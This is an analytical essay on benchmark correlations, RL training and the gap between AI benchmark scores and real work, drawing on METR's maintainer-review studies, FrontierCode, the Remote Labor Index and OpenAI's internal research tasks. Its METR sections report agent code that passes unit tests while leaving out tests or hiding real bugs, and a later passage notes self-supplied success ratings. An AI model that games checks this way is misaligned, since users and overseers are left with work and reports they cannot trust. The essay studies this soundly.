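Size is another reason one model might beat another at nearly everything. Kearns studied open-weight models, whose sizes are public, and found that the general factor was mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu's summary, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. When Kearns subtracted the score expected for a model of each size, the average correlation between benchmark scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposed a statistical model that separates size from ability. In it, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than a method based on principal components.

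In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. A statistical model with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fit the scores best. The general factor rose very consistently with model size, but the relation between size and ordinary scores varied a lot with who had submitted the model and how they had trained it. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models grow, their performance can improve on one benchmark and worsen on another.

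These results considerably weaken the argument from correlations. Developers fix a model's size before RL begins. If larger models learn more of everything in pretraining, benchmark scores will correlate even if each model learns only tricks for particular formats during RL. So the general factor may be real but provide little evidence about RL environments.

Size may matter less for the newest commercial models. Zhu knew the training compute, which largely depends on model size and the amount of data, for only 58 models. Among those, adjusting for both compute and release date did not lower the first factor's share more than adjusting for release date alone. The sample is small, and most developers no longer publish the compute figures needed to enlarge it.

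### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

If RL on selected tasks makes skills more separate, the general factor should have weakened as developers came to rely on RL. Krakauer's results seem to show exactly this. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component's share changed as follows:

| Period | Models | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
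| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

But the last row includes only four models. With so few, even four unrelated tests would produce a first component explaining around 60% of the variance, because a few points nearly always fall roughly along some line by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the data are insufficient to confirm a second factor. Some benchmarks were also close to their maximum scores by then, and when every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers the correlations. Zhu's much larger set of 2026 scores again has a dominant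 first factor, although the two studies used different benchmarks.

### One factor can coexist with uneven skills

A general factor is compatible with the jagged profile that Karpathy described, in which a model is brilliant at one task and hopeless at another. A correlation measures whether the models that score higher on one task also tend to score higher on another, regardless of how high the scores are overall. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in mathematics and 5%, 10% and 15% at planning a conference, the correlation is 1, even though all three are very bad at planning conferences.

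*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor summarized the scores of 156 models on 10 ordinary benchmarks. The researchers then gave ten recent models versions of psychological tests designed for people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and shouldn't search a box again without a reason. People who could see a record of their moves scored about 98%. GPT-5 scored 99% in one version that gave it both a picture and a written description of the boxes, but 63% with only the picture. Scores on the new tests still correlated with scores on the ordinary benchmarks.

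Correlations between benchmark scores can't reveal a weakness that all developers share. If every company trains on tasks with clear instructions and none trains on vague requests, all their models may be poor at vague requests while the general factor stays just as strong.

### Does practice raise g in people?

Students who are good at Latin tend to be good at mathematics, but a year of Latin lessons doesn't teach anyone algebra. Spearman's correlations describe differences between people, whereas the dispute over RL is about how practice changes a single learner. Psychologists have studied the effects of practice separately, and Sommer and Arendasy (2025) review the results in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*.

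Practice raises test scores. Retaking an identical test adds about 0.4 standard deviations on average, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Taking a different version the second time adds a little over 0.2. Practicing with sample questions adds 0.22 to 0.40, and coaching adds 0.33 to 0.64. Gains are larger when the practice questions are more like those on the test.

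However, practice doesn't seem to improve g. Sommer and Arendasy conclude that the gains are confined to narrow abilities specific to the tests people practiced. One explanation is that people gradually learn which strategy works best for each kind of question. In a study that tracked eye movements, people did switch to better strategies after a tutorial.

Practice also left the relations between the tests and g unchanged. If coaching adds 10 points to everyone's score on one test, every correlation stays the same, even though the scores on that test now overstate ability. Correlated benchmark scores could mislead in the same way, because the correlations could persist even if developers taught to the test a great deal, as long as they did it to a similar extent.

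*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) found that education was associated with higher scores on particular parts of an IQ test, but not with a higher g. It used data on people followed from childhood to old age and controlled for their intelligence before they differed in schooling. Schooling is much more varied than coaching, so this result is discouraging for the idea that variety alone produces general ability, though particular skills such as a large vocabulary are still useful.

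Not all the evidence points this way. *We Can Boost IQ* describes experiments in which people took two intelligence tests at once, one through earphones and one on a screen. After eight sessions they had improved on both, and the variation shared by tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) had increased. The experimenter thinks that practicing the right tasks can lead to broad improvement, but other psychologists dispute this.

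Successive model releases are more like successive generations of people than like individuals coached for a test, because scores on many tests rise together. *To g or Not to g?* examines the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next, in children aged 7 to 15. A general rise described the data reasonably well, but eight of the 11 subtests rose somewhat more or less than it would predict. So even in people, a broad rise in scores isn't simply a rise in the general factor, g.

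The comparison with people is limited because a person brings a largely developed brain to a few hours of practice, while a developer can enlarge a model and change all of its weights over millions of attempts. The experiments in which training on office work improved software engineering are also more direct evidence about models than any study of schoolchildren. But the human case still shows that a strong general factor can exist in a population even when practice doesn't raise it.

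### An unusual test

The correlations rule out the possibility that every model has its own unrelated set of strengths. To find out why the scores correlate, Burnham proposed testing whether an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual skill also correlates with general capability. It should in the deep world, but the correlation should be much weaker in the contingent world, because no developer has worked on that skill.

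Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) attempts such a test with 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't prepare for it. Models have improved at these puzzles, although Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any developer trained them on the game. It also reports that models do nearly as well at rebuilding software in rare programming languages as in common ones.

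These results count against the strongest version of the contingent world, in which a skill improves only if a developer pays for it. But the test is less unusual than it sounds, because the models' training data probably includes a lot about the well-known game, and looking several moves ahead is also useful in chess, mathematics and programming. The puzzles also have clear goals and answers that a program can check, so they can't show whether skill extends to work that has neither.

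Comparing developers with one another would be more informative than measuring general improvement. Epoch AI already plots scores on another unusual game against what its index would predict. Suppose the index predicts 60% on the secret puzzles for two models released in the same month, but one scores 58% and the other 35%. With 100 puzzles, the difference is more than three standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The second developer may have raised its index score by training its model for the benchmarks in the index, or the model may be bad at board games. Several unusual tests with little in common would help distinguish between these explanations, because a model with an inflated index score should score below the prediction on most of them.

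Even then, a model could do well on unusual tests because of its size and pretraining. A developer could isolate the effect of RL by giving its model the same tests before and after RL. Both versions would have the same size and pretraining, so any improvement on a game neither was trained to play would have to come from the RL.

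## Why models with high scores do less well in real work

Zhu could predict a model's scores on benchmarks of paid work from its other scores, but that doesn't show whether anyone could use the model's work. METR has examined this twice with software by having a program test a piece of work and then asking someone to judge the same work as if they had to use it.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked its code with the developers' own tests, which the agent never saw. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

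METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could add the code to its official version without much further work. None of the attempts was good enough, although four had passed every test.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
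| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The second row alone would have ruled out 14 of the 15 attempts. The agent left out the same thing nearly every time, so the failures didn't come from small, independent errors adding up over a long job.

Training on benchmark-like tasks could explain why the model left out tests and documentation. In the SWE-bench format, a model gets no credit for writing its own tests. METR suggests that reliance on RLVR may make models better at work that a program can grade than at other work. But many human programmers also skip tests and documentation, and models learn from their code in pretraining. The study covers only one model and doesn't include a version of it from before RL, so we can't tell from it which influence mattered.

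Missing context is a less likely explanation, because the developers of both projects discuss their work in public and METR's researchers judged that none of the tasks required private knowledge. The projects do have very strict standards, though, and a small company might have accepted the four attempts that passed.

A success rate of zero also makes the agent look less useful than it was. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to fix an average attempt, and 26 minutes to fix one that had passed the tests. Doing the work from scratch took about 78 minutes. But the agent would save time overall only if instructing it and reading its code took less time than this difference. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

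### What maintainers would merge

METR's researchers didn't decide what goes into those projects. For the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers who did, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The fixes came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a fix.

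Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions. METR measured this by including 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, so the adjusted merge rate was roughly 32%. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't properly solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed real bugs too. At METR's request, the maintainers didn't count missing tests, the most common fault from 2025, against a fix.

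Maintainers reviewed the same fixes that the tests scored, so differences in format or length between benchmark tasks and other tasks can't explain the gap. Leaked solutions are also an unlikely cause, even though OpenAI dropped this benchmark partly because models had been trained on it. A model that reproduces the original fix from its training data should do well on the tests and with the maintainers.

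That leaves the weak grader as the direct cause, but training may have made its weakness matter more. Training against unit tests does little to reward code that people can easily maintain. If this effect were strong, we would expect maintainers to accept a smaller share of passing fixes as AI developers did more RL. METR's results don't clearly show this. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Merge rates did rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate is shaky. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

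GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. This resembles the experiment proposed earlier, in which two models with equal scores do the same work and one is less useful. The difference probably comes from their training, but we don't know what caused it. OpenAI may have relied more heavily on unit tests, or Anthropic may have added training on code quality.

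METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a fix after a maintainer complains. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this problem in 27 tasks and found it in only one. OpenAI had found serious faults far more often in SWE-bench Verified, but had looked only at tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently.

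### Grading what the request leaves out

If maintainers can say what they would accept, a benchmark can include their standards. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode this way. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with the maintainers' rubric, which covers things like style and project conventions. A solution that fails any "blocking" requirement scores zero.

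Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October that puts more weight on unstated requirements a good engineer would infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough engineer would fix both.

Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4, which asks for a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The prompt lists the features the model can leave out and describes the hidden tests, including the requirement that the new program be at least 5,000 times as fast. Models have become very good at following such careful instructions, but in Cognition's experience with Devin, they still have trouble working out what a user wants.

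| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The score is a weighted total of rubric items, not the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. A solution that meets every blocking requirement can still lose points for lesser faults, so at least 49.1% of the solutions must have met all the blocking requirements, and the share is probably higher.

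Part of the drop in scores from version 1.1 to 2.0 comes from tasks having 43% more blocking requirements. If a model's score is its chance of meeting all of them, and they are independent and equally hard, Opus 5.5's score should fall from 54.6% to 42% (0.546^1.43) and Kimi K3's from 44.2% to 31%. Opus 5.5 scored slightly above 42%, but Kimi K3 scored only 17.7%, so the extra requirements would account for about half of its drop.

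The other half could have several causes. The new tasks need larger changes, and their unstated requirements may be harder to guess. Some developers may also have trained on tasks that resembled the old version more than the new one. The table doesn't show which of these causes matter, because a stronger model would also lose less on harder tasks if no developer had trained for either version.

FrontierCode 2.0 is still a benchmark that developers can imitate. Once a maintainer writes an unspoken expectation into a rubric, developers can produce thousands of tasks that each contain a second, unmentioned bug and reward the model for finding it. That would be teaching to the test, but any software team would want a model to check for similar bugs.

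### From 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, although the best models already solved about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

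A freelancer usually works from a written brief and some files, without knowing much about the client's company, so missing context should matter less here than in a permanent job. That makes undocumented company customs an unlikely explanation for the 2.5%. More likely, the agents lacked some of the necessary skills or made at least one serious mistake in nearly every project.

The later rise looks especially steep because each project is scored only on whether it meets the professional standard. If the quality of an agent's work varies between projects along a bell curve, its average project is 1.96 standard deviations below the standard when 2.5% of projects meet it, 0.81 below at 21%, and 0.22 below at 41.3%. On this assumption, going from Opus 5.5's 21% to Fable 5.2's 41.3% took about half as much improvement in quality as going from 2.5% to 21%.

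Still, the same two models are only 3.6 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on more of the kind of work freelancers do. Its models may also have been closer to their limits in software than in other fields, or the effort settings may have differed.

The gap between scores and real work may be closing, or developers may have learned to train for the index. By November 2026 they had known about it for a year, and they can hire freelancers to produce similar projects for training. However, people pay for freelance work, so a model that has learned to do it is more useful even if its developer only wanted a higher score. Whether a developer trained for the test or for the job matters less the more closely the test resembles the job.

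What does matter is whether the improvement extends to other work. Researchers could commission new projects of the same kinds after a model has finished training, and also projects of kinds the index doesn't include. The numbers below are invented:

| | Index | New projects, same kinds | New kinds of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 41% | 39% | 25% |
| Older model | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| Newer model's lead | 20 | 18 | 7 |

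These results would suggest that leaked projects contributed little to the newer model's lead, but that most of it was limited to familiar kinds of project. If the newer model were also 18 points ahead on the new kinds, the gap would be closing more generally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point lead, researchers would need about 540 projects for each model, which would be expensive. Freelance platforms might have cheaper evidence, such as how often clients accept AI-made work without asking for changes.

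### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The agents at AI companies already do real work that nobody selected for a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the subtitle "The jagged frontier," measures how they do at the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

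| Kind of task | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

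The 54-point difference between the last two rows suggests a jagged profile. But writing serving code, which runs a finished model so that people can use it, is probably also harder for people than watching a training run, and probably takes longer.

If agents fail at a constant rate, as Ord assumes, then agents that complete 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 79% of 55-minute tasks and 25% of tasks that take about five hours and 20 minutes. So if the monitoring tasks took roughly a sixth as long as the others, the agents could be equally good at both kinds of work per minute of human effort.

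OpenAI's other figures make task length a less convincing explanation. Under the same assumption, agents would complete only 21% of six-hour tasks, but they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. For one curve to fit both of the October figures, monitoring tasks would have to take about 12 minutes and serving tasks about 11 hours. Length could still be part of the explanation, but the serving code probably also has some special difficulty. The calculation is rough, partly because researchers may give an agent only the long tasks that suit it.

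The simplest version of the narrowness view also doesn't easily explain these figures. Developers have trained models on coding more heavily than on almost anything else, yet the agents did worst on serving code. A better explanation may be that this code depends on a company's private software and hardware. Models were also worse at locating bugs in projects outside SWE-bench Verified than in its twelve familiar repositories.

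The doubling since March doesn't necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good, because, as OpenAI warned, researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, according to The Rundown AI. The report also found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

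Researchers still complain about the agents' judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that some interviewees criticized "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But the median person in a survey of 101 said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These opinions are compatible because researchers can give an agent the tasks it does well and keep the rest. Its weaknesses therefore matter less to them than they would to someone who needed it to do a whole job.

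Such figures depend heavily on how success is defined. The Rundown AI also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and it supplied some of the ratings itself. We can't compare this figure with OpenAI's 46%.

### Measuring a jagged profile

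TinyFish traces the phrase "jagged frontier" to a 2023 Harvard study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and can't do. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can be on opposite sides of it. Karpathy applies the same idea to a single model when he describes it as both a genius polymath and a confused grade schooler.

An average score hides this unevenness. Suppose people and one model succeed 60% of the time at each of five tasks, while a second model scores 100%, 100%, 60%, 20% and 20%. Both models average 60%, but the standard deviation of their scores is 0 for the first and about 36 points for the second. If a job requires all five tasks and the outcomes are independent, the first model finishes it 7.8% of the time and the second 2.4%.

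To measure jaggedness properly, we need to know how hard each task is for people. ADeLe is a set of 18 ability scales meant to measure this. The ADeLe Team decided in advance which abilities to include, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. Experts helped write rubrics for rating how much of each ability a task requires. According to Leech's essay, the levels are supposed to reflect how rare an ability is among people. Comparing a model's success on increasingly demanding tasks then gives its level on each scale.

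The team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right on kinds of task the prediction method hadn't seen. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method correctly told which was which between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A general factor can coexist with very uneven skills, so the team seems to go too far in thinking that models can't both be jagged and have only one to three underlying abilities. But choosing the scales in advance makes it possible to find a weakness that all models share, which factor analysis would miss.

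In *AI in 2025*, Leech used ADeLe to check whether RL had made models more jagged. He calculated the standard deviation of each model's ability levels:

| Model | Spread of abilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 0.89 |

The spread in scores increased by far the most between GPT-3 and GPT-4, before developers relied heavily on RLVR. It stayed the same for o1, an early reasoning model, then rose by about 7% with o3. These figures therefore give little support to the idea that RL is the main reason models are uneven. The early increase may also be partly an artifact, because scores have less room to vary when a model scores low on everything.

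Leech found that 11% of o3's abilities declined, which is slightly better evidence for the narrowness view. But with 18 scales, that is only two abilities, and a small measurement error could make an ability appear to decline. The comparison also ends with a model from 2025. Repeating the calculation for models from late 2026, with copies from before and after RL, would be much more informative.

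### Which explanation fits which case

The four main explanations for the gap are test-like training, missing context, weak graders and compounding errors. They don't fit all the cases equally well:

| Case | Test-like training | Missing context | Weak graders | Compounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Possible | Unlikely | Strong evidence | Little role |
| METR, 2026 | Possible | Possible, for project conventions | Strong evidence | Little role |
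| FrontierCode 2.0 | Possible | Likely, by design | Smaller role | Likely |
| Remote Labor Index | Possible | Smaller role | Unclear | Likely |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Unclear | Likely for serving code | Unclear | Partial |

Test-like training is only a possible explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and real work, because none of these studies compares models with known differences in training. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of weak graders, because training and benchmarks often rely on the same kind of unit tests.

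A developer could check whether RL makes test scores more misleading by repeating METR's 2026 study on copies of one model from before and after RL. Suppose the earlier copy passes the tests on 30% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those fixes, so 15% of its attempts are usable. After RL, the model passes on 60%. If maintainers still accept half of the passing fixes, 30% of attempts are usable and the tests are just as misleading as before. If they accept only 35%, 21% of attempts are usable, and training has improved the model more at passing tests than at writing good code. The model is more useful in both cases, but in the second its test score exaggerates the improvement.

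To tell missing context from lack of skill, maintainers would need to explain why they rejected a fix and let the model try again. If most fixes became acceptable after one round of comments, the models had mainly lacked information about what the maintainers wanted. But if a model broke the code while correcting its style, then brought back the style problems when it repaired the code, it would have the problem Sutskever described, and more context wouldn't be enough.

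Compounding errors are easier to isolate. Researchers could divide a failed freelance project into parts and give the agent a correct starting point for each one. If the agent succeeds at 95% of the parts but rarely completes the whole project, the problem is accumulated mistakes. If it reliably fails at the same part, such as checking that a drawing matches the client's measurements, it has a specific weakness. Researchers would still need to know what the agent was trained on to tell whether training on test-like tasks caused the failure.
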